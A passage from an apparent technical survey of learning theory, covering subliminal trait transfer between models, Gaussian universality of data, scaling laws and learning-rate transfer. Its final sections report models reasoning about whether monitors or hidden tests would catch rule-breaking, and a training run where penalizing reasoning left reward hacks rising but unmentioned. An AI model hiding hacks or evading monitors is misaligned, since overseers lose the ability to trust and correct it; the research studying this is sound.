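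The researchers fine-tuned small Pythia and OLMo models to prefer a particular animal, had them write number sequences, and trained students on the filtered sequences. Each student had a matched control trained on numbers from an unbiased model. They tried many training settings and counted the students that were more likely to name the animal than every control was. The table gives this count and those students' median gain in probability over their matched controls.

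| Shared by teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia: starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: order of pretraining data only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia: neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo: same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: starting weights only | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo: pretraining data only | 48% | 3.4 |
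| OLMo: neither | 37% | 2.5 |

Chance can't explain the weak results. In the Pythia comparison with neither property shared, 5,010 students exceeded every control. Random relabelling of the runs produced more than 586 such students only 5% of the time. The largest gain in that group was 61 points. Preferences even passed between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures. But four out of five Pythia runs with neither property shared did not beat every control, so a smaller experiment could easily have missed the effect.

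A shared start is therefore sufficient in theory, but only in the sense that the first step can't go in the wrong direction. In Pythia, sharing a start greatly strengthened the effect. In OLMo, sharing only the starting weights made no clear difference. Sharing the whole model helped in both families. This fits the theorem, because fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights, which differ between models that had the same random start but different pretraining.

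The tests also produced results that the theorem does not explain. Tang and colleagues used copies of Pythia from different stages of pretraining as both teacher and student. Transfer was weak at early stages and then rose sharply, although teacher and student always started with identical weights and the early teachers had already learned the preference. Some checkpoints were better teachers than students. Across pairs of checkpoints, the product of a teacher factor and a student factor, corrected for how close the checkpoints were, explained 95% to 98% of the variation in transfer, but no one has derived these factors from theory.

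When the student wrote ordinary text and learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, known as soft labels, sharing a model with the teacher gave no consistent advantage. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. This is weaker evidence of a hidden channel, because the probabilities include those of animal names. In a version that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, removing the animal names sharply reduced transfer between copies of the same model. When a 160-million-parameter Pythia taught a 410-million-parameter one, removing the names left almost no transfer.

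The models were small, and the traits were harmless preferences for animals, trees and colours. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability. The results therefore don't show how easily misalignment would pass between large models from different developers.

### Adapters, steering vectors and accidental links

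Researchers disagree about what happens inside the language models, and one dispute concerns LoRA. Nief and colleagues found that transfer is strongest at an intermediate rank (the size of the matrices LoRA adds), such as 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and disappears when all the weights are trained. They also found that transfer is fragile. A student fine-tuned at rank 8 with a system prompt calling it ChatGPT named wolves in 97.9% of its answers under that prompt, but in only 0.9% under Qwen's standard prompt.

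Tang and colleagues did get transfer in Pythia when they trained all the weights, so transfer doesn't always require LoRA. Their model was more than 40 times smaller than the Qwen model, which might explain the difference. The learning rate might also matter, because a rate that suits training a small adapter may not suit training all the weights.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) argues that the teacher's instruction acts mainly like a steering vector, a fixed vector added to the model's internal activations. Training on the teacher's numbers gives the student a similar vector. In the paper's experiments, adding the vector to a model without any instruction produced numbers that passed on the trait, while removing it from the instructed teacher prevented almost all transfer. If an animal's vector had no effect on the original model's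 preferences, the preference for that animal didn't transfer. This account helps connect the theorem with instructed teachers, because adding a fixed vector is equivalent to changing a bias term in the network.

Tang and colleagues found evidence against two further claims by Blank and colleagues. Blank and colleagues report that plain gradient descent fails and that an adaptive optimizer such as Adam is necessary, but Tang and colleagues succeeded with plain gradient descent at a much higher learning rate. Tang and colleagues also found that the strength of the teacher's own preference accounts for most of the link between steering and transfer. Blank and colleagues say that the vector doesn't explain the whole effect.

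Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, asked whether the link between an animal and certain numbers comes from meaning or is an accident of the model's weights. If it comes from meaning, a model that prefers cats might write more nines because cats are said to have nine lives. Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. Noise should weaken meaningful links but create new accidental ones, which the teacher and student share. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama, which supports the accidental explanation. *Subliminal Learning as a Byproduct of Superposition* (2025) adds support, since preventing unrelated concepts from sharing the same internal directions suppressed subliminal learning in its two toy models.

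Hadley and Gultepe also found that students imitate a steering vector if the teacher was steered with one, but not if the teacher was given an instruction. This appears to contradict Blank and colleagues, but the two teams measured different vectors. Blank and colleagues calculated theirs from the effect of the instruction, whereas Hadley and Gultepe used the model's activations when it was asked to talk about the animal. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because Hadley and Gultepe also tried and failed to train a steering vector directly on an instructed teacher's numbers.

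Accidental links can't easily explain transfer between models with different starting weights, since those links would differ between the models. Some of the signal may instead lie in how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with numbers drawn independently at the frequencies the teacher used. Between copies of the same model, these numbers preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. Cloud and colleagues had found that shuffling the numbers across answers removed most of the effect in GPT-4.1 nano, so where the signal lies seems to depend on the model.

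## Checking the Gaussian assumption

Most of the formulas so far assume Gaussian inputs. Images, text and a language model's internal activations aren't Gaussian, yet a student trained on them sometimes has the same error as one trained on Gaussian inputs with the same mean and covariance (the Gaussian substitute). When the errors match, the formulas apply to real data once someone has measured its covariance. Whether they match depends largely on how the labels relate to the structure of the data.

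### Sums of many weak features

A linear student uses an input only through the weighted sum w·x. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent terms is close to Gaussian if no term dominates. One measure of closeness is the kurtosis, the average fourth power of a variable scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, which is 3 for a Gaussian. If the coordinates of x are independent and equal to ±1, and the squared weights add up to 1, the kurtosis of the sum is

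3 − 2·(w₁⁴ + … + w_d⁴).

For independent ±1 inputs and 1,000 equal weights, the kurtosis of the weighted sum is 2.998, close to the Gaussian value of 3. If one weight accounts for half of the squared length, the kurtosis drops to about 2.5. The perceptron that compares binary numbers departed from the formula arccos(R)/π because a few leading weights dominate its sum.

The central limit theorem doesn't settle the matter, because it requires weights that are independent of the inputs. Training fits the weights to the training examples, so the sums on those examples are usually far from Gaussian, even when the inputs are exactly Gaussian. Saeed and Montanari (2022), in *Universality of Empirical Risk Minimization*, therefore take another route. They turn the real inputs X gradually into Gaussian ones G through the mixtures sin(t)·X + cos(t)·G, and show that the lowest achievable training loss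 hardly changes on the way. The student's output may depend on any fixed number of weighted sums, and the loss need not be convex. The main conditions are:

- The numbers of examples and features grow in proportion.
- The weighted sums have light tails, and the loss has no abrupt jumps.
- Every weight vector that training could choose, and the teacher's own, gives a nearly Gaussian sum on a fresh input.

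The last condition is the most likely to fail on real data. The theorem also covers only the training loss. Extending it to the test error takes further assumptions, though a convex loss with a ridge penalty is usually enough. If many weight vectors fit the data perfectly, the results cover the lowest and highest test errors among them, but not the error of the one gradient descent finds.

Hu and Lu (2020), in *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features*, proved the conjecture about random features that Dhifallah and Lu had assumed. Each feature is σ(f·g), where g is a Gaussian input, f is a random weight vector of length about 1 and σ is the nonlinearity. In the proportional limit, the student's training and test errors stay the same if we replace the feature with

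c₀ + c₁·(f·g) + c₂·(independent Gaussian noise).

Here c₀ is the average of σ(z) for a standard Gaussian z, c₁ is the average of z·σ(z), and c₂ makes the variances match. For a ReLU unit, c₀ = 0.40, c₁ = 0.50 and c₂ = 0.30. The student's output is then equivalent to a linear function of the input plus noise, so it cannot reproduce the nonlinear part of a target.

The proof requires a smooth, convex loss, a strongly convex penalty and an odd σ, which excludes ReLU. In simulations with 200 input dimensions and 600 examples, ReLU features still matched the prediction. The proportional limit matters more. *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (2025) reports that the equivalence can fail for random features under quadratic scaling, where the problem size grows with the square of the input dimension.

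### Tests on images

Pesce, Krzakala and colleagues (2023), in *Are Gaussian data all you need?*, tested the Gaussian assumption on three image datasets: MNIST digits, Fashion-MNIST clothing and greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs. They passed the images through a random layer and replaced the real labels with labels generated by a random teacher vector. The Gaussian formulas closely predicted the training and test errors of ridge and logistic regression, including the double descent peak and the number of examples above which no weight vector fits every label.

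Without the random layer, on raw images or images processed by a fixed wavelet transform, the training error of ridge regression still matched the Gaussian prediction, but the test error clearly deviated from it. Pesce and colleagues attribute this deviation to differences in covariance between clusters in the data, which a random layer reduces.

A random teacher is almost unrelated to the clusters in the images, whereas real labels often indicate which cluster an image belongs to. Pesce and colleagues studied labels that are related to the clusters, using synthetic data with two Gaussian clusters centred at μ and −μ. Even a small overlap between the teacher and μ changed the errors. Suppose the centres are one standard deviation from the origin, the teacher points along μ and its labels are noiseless. At 1.2 examples per dimension and a ridge penalty of 0.7, their formula gives an error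 11% lower than for a single Gaussian cloud with equal variance in every direction.

For ridge regression, though, this mismatch arises only because the single cloud lacks the extra variance that the two centres create along μ. The substitute as defined here, a Gaussian with the full covariance of the two clusters, gives exactly the same 11%. With other losses, matching the covariance is not always enough.

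In *The Underlying Scaling Laws and Universal Statistical Structure of Complex Datasets*, Levi and Oz (2023) found that most of the variances in five image datasets follow a power law, and that Gaussian data with suitable correlations reproduce it. For Fashion-MNIST the k-th largest variance falls roughly as k^(−1.25), and adding noise to the images flattens the curve. *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (2025) approximates a kernel's relevant properties on real data from the covariance alone. However, kernel ridge regression uses squared error, which is the most favourable case for replacing real data with Gaussian data.

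### What makes the substitute fail

A trained weight vector is the sum of its average over training sets, written m below, and a random remainder. The remainder spreads over many features, so it contributes something close to Gaussian noise to w·x. The average points towards whatever predicts the label, which may be only one or two features. Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization*, derive the consequence for convex training. On a new input,

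w·x ≈ m·x + s·z,

where z is standard Gaussian noise and s a constant. The sum is Gaussian exactly when m·x is. Their derivation relies on a conjectured extension of a theorem about Gaussian data, and on the assumption that the trained weights are themselves nearly Gaussian.

*The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures* (Mai and Liao, 2025) proves a similar result for a narrower model. Each input is a combination of independent factors, a few of which shift with the class label while the rest are noise. A Gaussian substitute that matches the mean and covariance of each class gives the right training and test errors if and only if the informative factors are Gaussian within each class. The noise factors can have any distribution with a bounded fourth moment.

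Squared error is a partial exception. If the labels are a linear function of the input plus noise, the average squared error of ridge regression depends only on means and covariances, so the substitute predicts it even when w·x isn't Gaussian. Yaakoubi and colleagues trained on features with two-peaked distributions, using 50 examples in 30 dimensions. The substitute predicted the error when they used squared loss, but not when they mixed in some absolute loss. The formulas for double descent, covariate shift and spurious cues in ridge regression therefore depend less on the Gaussian assumption than those for perceptrons or logistic reward models.

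The exception has a drawback in classification. Mai and Liao show that a classifier trained with squared loss is as accurate on the real data as one trained on the substitute, so it doesn't benefit when the informative factors are non-Gaussian. In their simulations, logistic loss beat squared loss with the best possible ridge penalty when one informative factor took only the values ±1, but not when all the factors were Gaussian.

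Squared loss also doesn't help if inputs vary a lot in overall length. Mai and Liao cite work by El Karoui in which a random scale factor on each input changes the error of ridge regression, whatever the covariance.

Yaakoubi and colleagues also trained a classifier on two classes of MNIST images with their real labels. The scores within each class were visibly non-Gaussian, and a prediction that assumed Gaussian scores did not match the measured performance. Pesce and colleagues found close agreement also using MNIST, but with random labels and a random layer.

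### Two classes with equal means and variances

The Gaussian substitute sometimes loses all the information that distinguishes two classes. Suppose every coordinate of an input is an independent standard Gaussian in both classes, except that the first coordinate in class A is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first coordinate still has mean 0 and variance 1 in both classes and is uncorrelated with the rest, so both classes have the same Gaussian substitute, and no learner can do better than chance on it.

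On the real data, a learner can assign an input to class A whenever the absolute value of its first coordinate is within h of 1. This rule never misclassifies members of class A, and it misclassifies only the few members of class B that also meet the condition.

| Learner | Error on the substitute | Error on the real data |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, boundary through the origin | 50% | 50% |
| Band with h = 0.1 | 50% | 4.8% |
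| Band with h = 0.01 | 50% | 0.5% |

The linear learner fails because reversing the sign of every input leaves both classes unchanged. The classes first differ in the fourth moment of the first coordinate, which is 1 in class A and 3 in class B. Saeed and Montanari use a similar contrast between ±1 and Gaussian coordinates to show why their theorem needs its last condition. With a loss that is zero only when |w·x| = 1, a weight vector that picks out a single coordinate fits the ±1 data perfectly, but no weight vector can perfectly fit a large enough Gaussian dataset.

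The band learner knew which coordinate to use. *Learning from higher-order correlations, efficiently* (Székely, Bardone and colleagues, 2023) studies a version in which the special direction is unknown. In d dimensions, about d examples contain enough information to tell the classes apart, but a broad class of fast algorithms needs about d². For d = 1,000, that is a million examples instead of a thousand. In the experiments, two-layer neural networks succeeded with about d² examples, while random-feature students were still at chance. A slight mismatch in variance would make the direction much easier to find, just as a shifted mean removes the information-exponent barrier.

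Real images contain a lot of information of this kind. Székely and colleagues cite an experiment by Refinetti and colleagues, who trained deep networks on CIFAR-10 images after removing everything except the mean and covariance of each class. The networks' test accuracy fell by up to 65 percentage points.

### Words as inputs

Text is further from Gaussian than images are. A model receives each token as a list of zeros with a single 1 marking the token's identity, and most tokens are rare. By Zipf's law, the r-th most common word has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/r. In a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the 10,000th would occur about once in 114,000 words, and rarer words would make up 14% of the text. The 0-or-1 variable for the 10,000th word has a kurtosis of about 114,000, compared with 3 for a Gaussian. Even if words were independent, the kurtosis of the word's count would come within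 0.1 of the Gaussian value only in texts of more than a million words. If the correct label depends on one such word, as it might when a request names a dangerous chemical, the central limit theorem does not justify the Gaussian assumption.

*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose, Pope and colleagues, 2024) proves that the moments of this encoding are the frequencies of token combinations. The mean records how often each token occurs at each position, and the covariance adds the frequencies of pairs. A Gaussian substitute for text would therefore keep the pair frequencies and lose any pattern that appears only in combinations of three or more tokens.

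The distribution of words can also change what a model learns. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes experiments by Chan and colleagues in which transformers learned to pick up new patterns from their context only if the data had many rare classes and examples of a class came in bursts. When the same content was spread evenly, the models stored the answers in their weights instead.

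These problems concern raw tokens. A reward model's last layer receives activations that combine many tokens, and these activations may be much closer to Gaussian in the directions that matter.

### Simple statistics first

The Gaussian substitute can describe early training even when it fails later. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022) introduced the term "distributional simplicity bias" for networks' tendency to use the means of the data first, then covariances, and later higher-order patterns. Belrose and colleagues tested this by training image classifiers on real images and evaluating them on artificial ones. Between about 16 and 4,096 training steps, the networks assigned images to a new class if the researchers had changed only the distribution of each pixel's values to match that class. Later in training, this change was no longer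 enough for the networks to assign the images to the new class.

The same group tested Pythia language models on artificial text that preserved only the frequencies of single tokens or of adjacent pairs. The loss on this text fell early in training and then rose, as the models came to rely on longer patterns. It later fell to a new low, because the models had learned to infer the artificial text's statistics from context. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) finds that image-generating models also learn pairwise statistics before higher-order ones.

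*Sliding down the stairs* (2024) shows when the Gaussian approximation fails. It trains two-layer networks on data with an informative non-Gaussian direction and evaluates them on both that data and the Gaussian substitute. The networks perform similarly on the two until about 10 million steps, when they find that direction. They find it much sooner if it is correlated with a direction that already shows up in the covariance.

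The cause of this order is less certain than the order itself. *Position* (2026), an argument for studying how models change during training, points out that networks may learn frequent patterns first, and that these may tend to be the patterns low-order statistics can describe. The cause matters for alignment because a bias towards frequent patterns would delay learning a rare but simple rule, such as a single forbidden word, while a bias towards simple patterns would not.

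### Scaling laws from the statistics of text

An alternative to Gaussian inputs is to model text as a tree, in which a sentence expands into phrases and phrases into words. The closest common ancestor of two words n positions apart is typically about log n levels up. If each level weakens their correlation by a constant factor, the correlation falls as a power of n.

*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* uses this power law without assuming any particular tree:

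1. The strongest correlation between tokens n positions apart falls as n^(−β).
2. With P training tokens, sampling noise hides correlations weaker than about 1/√P. The model can therefore use context only up to a distance of about P^(1/(2β)).
3. The uncertainty about the next token, given the previous n, approaches its final value as n^(−γ).
4. If the model quickly learns to use the context within its reach, its excess loss falls as P^(−γ/(2β)).

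| Text | γ | β | Predicted exponent | Excess loss left after ten times more data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (simple generated stories) | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 | 65% |
| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 | 72% |

The exponents measured in small GPT-2-style models agreed with these predictions within uncertainty over most of the range of dataset sizes. The predicted exponent also fit LLaMA-style models trained on TinyStories. Solvable models rarely make accurate numerical predictions about real text. A Gaussian substitute would reproduce β, a property of the covariance, but not γ, which depends on combinations of many tokens.

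The prediction isn't fully independent of training, because the researchers estimated γ from the losses of trained models. Counting long word sequences directly is infeasible. The usable context in their experiments reached only a few tens of tokens, compared with the 100,000 or more that current models accept. They expect the law to fail for shallow networks and kernel methods, which learn hierarchical data poorly.

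The matching exponents are better evidence than the power-law shape. According to the same paper, *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found power-law learning curves even for data without power-law structure, such as random walks on graphs.

### A check for a given feature set

Anyone with a set of features and two-class labels can test whether the Gaussian substitute works for their data. For a reward model, the input can be the difference between two answers' features, and the label can be which answer was preferred.

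1. Reduce the features to a few hundred directions, making sure that the student's error barely changes. The covariance estimate needs many more examples than features. With 100 examples per feature, the variances it gives can still be off by about 20%.
2. Compute the mean and covariance of each class, and draw the same number of Gaussian inputs for each class.
3. Train the same student, with the same loss and penalty, on the real and the Gaussian data. Compare test errors at several training-set sizes, repeating each run to see how much the errors vary by chance.
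4. Average the student's weights over many training subsets to estimate m. Within each class, plot m·x for new inputs and compute its kurtosis. With 10,000 inputs, chance alone rarely moves a Gaussian's kurtosis outside 2.9 to 3.1.
5. Compare the spread of the inputs' lengths with that of the Gaussian inputs.
6. Repeat step 3 with labels from a random teacher vector, applied to both datasets. If the errors match for random labels but not for the real ones, the real labels depend on non-Gaussian structure.

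A match applies only to the student tested. In the example with equal means and variances, a linear student would pass step 3 because its error would be 50% on both datasets, so a small neural network is worth testing too. The check also covers only inputs like those in the sample, and many of an optimized policy's outputs would be unlike them.

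## Testing a prediction on language models

A formula that correctly predicts the error on one set of features may still fail to describe how a language model learns. Testing that requires an experiment on a language model, and the result means little unless the experimenter decides in advance which outcomes would count against the theory.

### Designing a test

Take the claim that the RL perceptron explains why language models learn slowly from right-or-wrong rewards. When an episode succeeds only if all T decisions are right, and training takes small steps, the perceptron's initial speed of learning is proportional to P^(T−1), where P is the probability of getting a single decision right. A test on mathematics problems could go as follows:

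1. Say what kind of claim it is. "Longer problems bring longer plateaus" concerns a curve's shape. "Rare success causes the plateau" concerns a mechanism. "Going from four steps to eight slows initial learning by a factor of 1/P⁴" is a number.
2. Find a measurable stand-in for each quantity. Nobody can measure the overlap R in a language model, because nobody knows the teacher's vector. But P is measurable: give the model the correct beginning of a solution and check its next step.
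3. Check the assumption behind the stand-in. If steps succeed independently, a model with P = 0.7 should solve 5.8% of eight-step problems before training. If the real rate is far from this, the theory doesn't apply.
4. Fix the free parameters. The theory can't say how fast a particular model learns, so one constant has to come from data. Fit it on four-step problems and don't touch it again.
5. Predict where the effect should vanish. If training rewards each correct step separately, the initial speed should no longer depend on T.
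6. Work out what a rival explanation predicts. For example, length alone might slow learning in proportion to T.

The table shows how much slower P should initially rise with eight steps than with four.

| Explanation | Slowdown at P = 0.7 | Slowdown at P = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| RL perceptron with REINFORCE | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| RL perceptron with GRPO's weighting | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Length alone | 2 | 2 |
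| RL perceptron, every correct step rewarded | 1 | 1 |

If a model trained with GRPO learned about half as fast on the longer problems, the result would fit both the perceptron and the rival. To tell them apart, the experimenter needs to measure the slowdown at two or more values of P, since only the perceptron predicts that it shrinks as P rises. Someone who forgot to adjust for GRPO would expect a slowdown by a factor of 4.2, measure 2.3 and wrongly reject the theory.

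### Curves that many theories produce

The most common error is to treat a learning curve with the predicted shape as confirmation. Suppose a language model's accuracy on single steps rises at a constant rate from 50% to 100% during training. Its success rate on 12-step problems is only 3.2% halfway through and 28% four fifths of the way through. The reward curve would show a plateau and then a sudden rise, even though single-step accuracy rose steadily. In the RL perceptron, single-step accuracy also stalls, so plotting it would distinguish the two explanations.

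A curve that rises and then falls is just as ambiguous. Gao and colleagues' formulas for best-of-k sampling and reinforcement learning become 2D − D² and D·(1 − log D) when both are rescaled to peak at a height of 1 and a distance D of 1. They differ by at most about 0.02 between D = 0.8 and D = 1.2, but at D = 2 they give 0 and 0.61. Measurements that stop soon after the peak can't distinguish them, because any smooth peak is close to a parabola near its top.

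A parameter fitted afterwards can also make a failed prediction look like a success, as with the exponent in the tests of the judge model. An experiment may also miss a real effect because it is too small. In the subliminal-learning tests on Pythia, 19% of runs with no shared weights or data order beat every control, so five independent runs would have had about a one-in-three chance of missing the effect.

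Predictions that a method can't learn something need particular care. Maleki and colleagues describe a case in which a standard kind of lower bound was misleading. The bound covers algorithms that use only noisy averages over the data. It implies that finding a hidden direction in p dimensions from noisy, symmetric four-way tables of numbers requires about p³ samples. Efficient methods that use eigenvalues and similar quantities need only about p², which for p = 100 means 10,000 samples instead of a million. A developer who used such a bound to argue that a model could not have learned a hidden pattern would first have to show that the bound covers the training method.

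### Learning rates that transfer from small to large networks

The best example of a theoretical prediction that works on language models concerns the learning rate, or step size η. Trying many learning rates on a large model is expensive, so developers would like to find the best one on a small model and reuse it. With the usual settings this fails, because the best rate falls as the network gets wider. The theory of infinitely wide networks gives a correction. For a hidden layer with N units, trained with Adam, the argument is short:

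1. Each unit in the next layer adds up N inputs multiplied by N weights. The starting weights are random and about 1/√N in size, so the terms mostly cancel and the sum is about 1.
2. One training step changes each weight by about η. These changes line up with the inputs, so their effects add up to about ηN instead of cancelling.
3. For a step to have the same effect at every width, η must be proportional to 1/N.

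A learning rate tuned at width 256 should therefore be divided by 32 at width 8,192. The full recipe, the maximal update parameterization (μP), has separate rules for other layers. Simon and colleagues show results from Yang and colleagues, who trained transformers of several widths on WikiText-2. The best learning rate fell as width grew under standard settings but hardly changed under μP.

This example sets a useful standard for other predictions because the exponent comes from the theory instead of a fit, the standard settings fail in the same experiment, and a developer can act on the result. Developers still have to find the best learning rate for the small model by trial and error. The theory also doesn't fully explain why transfer works so well, because it describes infinitely wide networks, while the width of real networks is much smaller than the size of their datasets. Simon and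 colleagues cite evidence that a few statistics of the network converge quickly as width grows and largely determine the best settings.

A counterpart for alignment would be a rule for how the KL penalty, or the number of candidates a judge chooses among, should change with model size. Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy reached its peak true reward at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller one, which hints that such a rule might exist. But their result is a measurement, and they did not derive it from theory.

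### The argument over "learning mechanics"

Simon and colleagues regard μP as an early product of a science they call learning mechanics, which would describe training as mechanics describes motion. They want it to start from the equations of training, make quantitative predictions that simple experiments can check, and cover the training process, internal representations and final weights together. They also want it to be intuitive, useful, and explicit about where it fails. They also argue that such a science would help governance, because a technology is difficult to regulate if nobody can describe it clearly.

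Much of the programme relies on the Discretization Hypothesis, which holds that real networks approximate infinite ones, as a weather model's grid approximates the atmosphere. Its proponents say it would be refuted if finite size had a general benefit that nothing else could provide.

Their paper answers several objections. They respond to the complaint that decades of work have produced no theory by saying that deep learning's success is recent and has given theorists far more to measure. They accept that language models may be too complicated to explain as a whole, but argue that theories of single parts, such as the learning rate, can be useful sooner. Some critics care only about a model's behaviour. In response, they compare learning mechanics to physics, the study of a network's internal mechanisms to biology, and the study of its personality and goals to psychology, and argue for all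 three. They also argue that people will need a theory they can read in order to oversee AI systems, even if those systems come to understand themselves before people do.

*Quick Paper Review*, a response posted online, argues that the field has mostly explained results that were already known, and that rules like μP could have come from experiments or a simple toy model. Engineers told the reviewer that academic theories of this kind had not helped with language models in practice.

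The point about toy models counts more against heavy mathematics than against solvable models, since a toy model that gives the right exponent has served its purpose. The charge that solvable models explain results after the fact is harder to answer. One exception is the prediction of learning-curve exponents from the statistics of text, though part of that prediction used the losses of trained models. Simon and colleagues themselves say that no framework can yet reliably predict such exponents across realistic settings.

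For alignment, the review's most serious objection is that learning mechanics doesn't try to discover which algorithm a particular network has learned, so it can't be used to audit that network. A comment below *Quick Paper Review* points out that almost any collection of particles can behave like a gas, but the force needed to break a piece of metal depends on flaws in that piece. Averages over random training sets suit properties that, like the behavior of a gas, don't depend on such details. Overoptimization may be one, since it has appeared in many models and with several training methods. Emergent misalignment looks more like fracture because it depends on minor properties of the training data.

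### Average and worst cases

Learning theory can offer guarantees that don't depend on a particular kind of data. In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) study a system that picks one of k answers from a reference policy. The system learns from earlier prompts, each with k answers correctly labeled as acceptable or unacceptable. The researchers ask when a single method can succeed for every true reward in a given class, every distribution of prompts, and every reference policy that produces an acceptable answer with probability at least γ.

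There must be enough candidates for at least one to be acceptable. With (1/γ)·log(1/ε) candidates, the chance that none is acceptable stays below ε. For γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, that is 47 candidates. The class of rewards must also have a finite "alignment dimension". Take a set of prompts with two answers each, and suppose that for every way of marking one answer in each pair acceptable and the other unacceptable, the class contains a reward that agrees. The alignment dimension is the size of the largest such set. If a reward accepts an answer whenever a weighted sum of D features is positive, the dimension is at most D. If the class contains every conceivable reward on an unlimited supply of prompts, the dimension is infinite and no method can give the guarantee.

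Because the guarantee is so general, it shows only that some finite amount of data is enough, whereas the perceptron formulas give the error at every sample ratio for one kind of data. Despite the term "worst case", the guarantee also doesn't cover an attacker who searches for failures. It holds for every distribution of prompts, but only if new prompts come from the same distribution as the training prompts, and the failures it permits can fall anywhere. The average errors calculated for ridge regression have the same limitation.

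### Agents that act over many steps

An agent's actions affect what it sees next, so it can reach inputs it handles badly even without an attacker. Suppose an agent makes mistakes on 1% of familiar inputs and 50% of unfamiliar ones, and that every input after its first mistake is unfamiliar. A calculation that draws every input from the training distribution predicts an average of one mistake in 100 steps, but the actual average is 19. The RL perceptron does not include this effect.

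A test on a language-model agent should measure errors separately on situations the agent reached by itself and on situations taken from the training data. If the two error rates differ, a prediction based on the training distribution will be wrong even if the formula behind it is exact.

### Students that react to supervision

In the usual models, a student responds to labels and rewards but not to whether somebody is checking. It can still show some behaviour that looks strategic. Suppose a shortcut gains 1 point if nobody checks and loses 9 if somebody does. The shortcut raises the average reward when fewer than 10% of outputs are checked, so reinforcement learning will encourage it at a checking rate of 5% and discourage it at 15%. A solvable model can include this effect because the checking rate is part of the reward.

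A strategic student would change its behaviour as soon as it had reason to think the checking rate had changed, before any new reward arrived. An experimenter can look for this by telling a model, without further training, that checking has stopped and comparing its behaviour before and after. Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, has published examples of models reasoning this way. One model, told not to use code for intermediate calculations, considered whether a monitor would notice if it did. In an impossible coding task, a model considered whether hidden tests would detect what it was doing.

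Solvable models can include a supervisor that changes, but it usually changes independently of the student, for example by continuing to learn from the ground truth. Developers also change their monitoring in response to what the student does. Modelling this requires two learners that react to each other, and the student's success then depends on what the supervisor has learned to look for.

### Penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning

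A training run at Google shows how much a fixed reward can explain. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes the run, in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning as well, and gives it as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what models write there. The details come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, while words about hacking in the reasoning became 61% less frequent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

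If the 26% reflects the number of hacks, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Unmentioned hacks rose from 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones fell only from 89 to 80. The number of telltale words fell much further than the number of open hacks, so a monitor that counted those words would have shown a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

The student doesn't have to be strategic for this to happen. A penalty on admitted shortcuts is a fixed reward, and training on it favours shortcuts that the student doesn't admit. In the reward-tilted policy, a penalty c for admitting a shortcut multiplies the odds of not admitting it by exp(c/β). The observed odds rose 4.5-fold, which corresponds to c = 1.5β. Because c/β was fitted to this one number, the match is not yet evidence for the solvable model.

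The comparison run offers a better test. Silent hacks carried no penalty and rose about 4.1-fold. If hacks are rare, the tilted policy can explain this rise only if hacking itself was strongly rewarded, and without the penalty the same reward should have made open hacks rise 4.1-fold too. But in a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, Google found that words about hacking stayed roughly constant. Either the two runs differed in more than the penalty, or the simple tilt is wrong and the model mostly learned not to mention shortcuts it would have taken anyway. Counting hacks in both runs, instead of words about hacking, would help decide between these explanations.

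Google takes the comparison as evidence that the penalty on reasoning caused the silence, and an earlier paper that thezvi quotes in *The Most Forbidden Technique* reported that direct pressure on written reasoning can hide reward hacking. But a KL penalty is another possible cause. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK's AI Security Institute, compared two reinforcement-learning runs in which models learned to hack. The model trained with a KL penalty gave reasoning that didn't match what it did, while the model trained without one gave faithful reasoning. Two runs are weak evidence, but they suggest that a test of Google's explanation should vary the two penalties separately.

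One alternative to fixed-teacher models starts from measurements of real training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and reports tests on several reinforcement-learning pipelines. One such rule is exact for the reward-tilted policy. As 1/β increases, the average level of any trait changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the reward. An experimenter could estimate the covariance between reward and silent hacking in a language model without knowing any teacher's vector. But the estimate holds only for the next small change in the policy, because training also changes the covariance. Predicting how the covariance changes would still require a model of the student.
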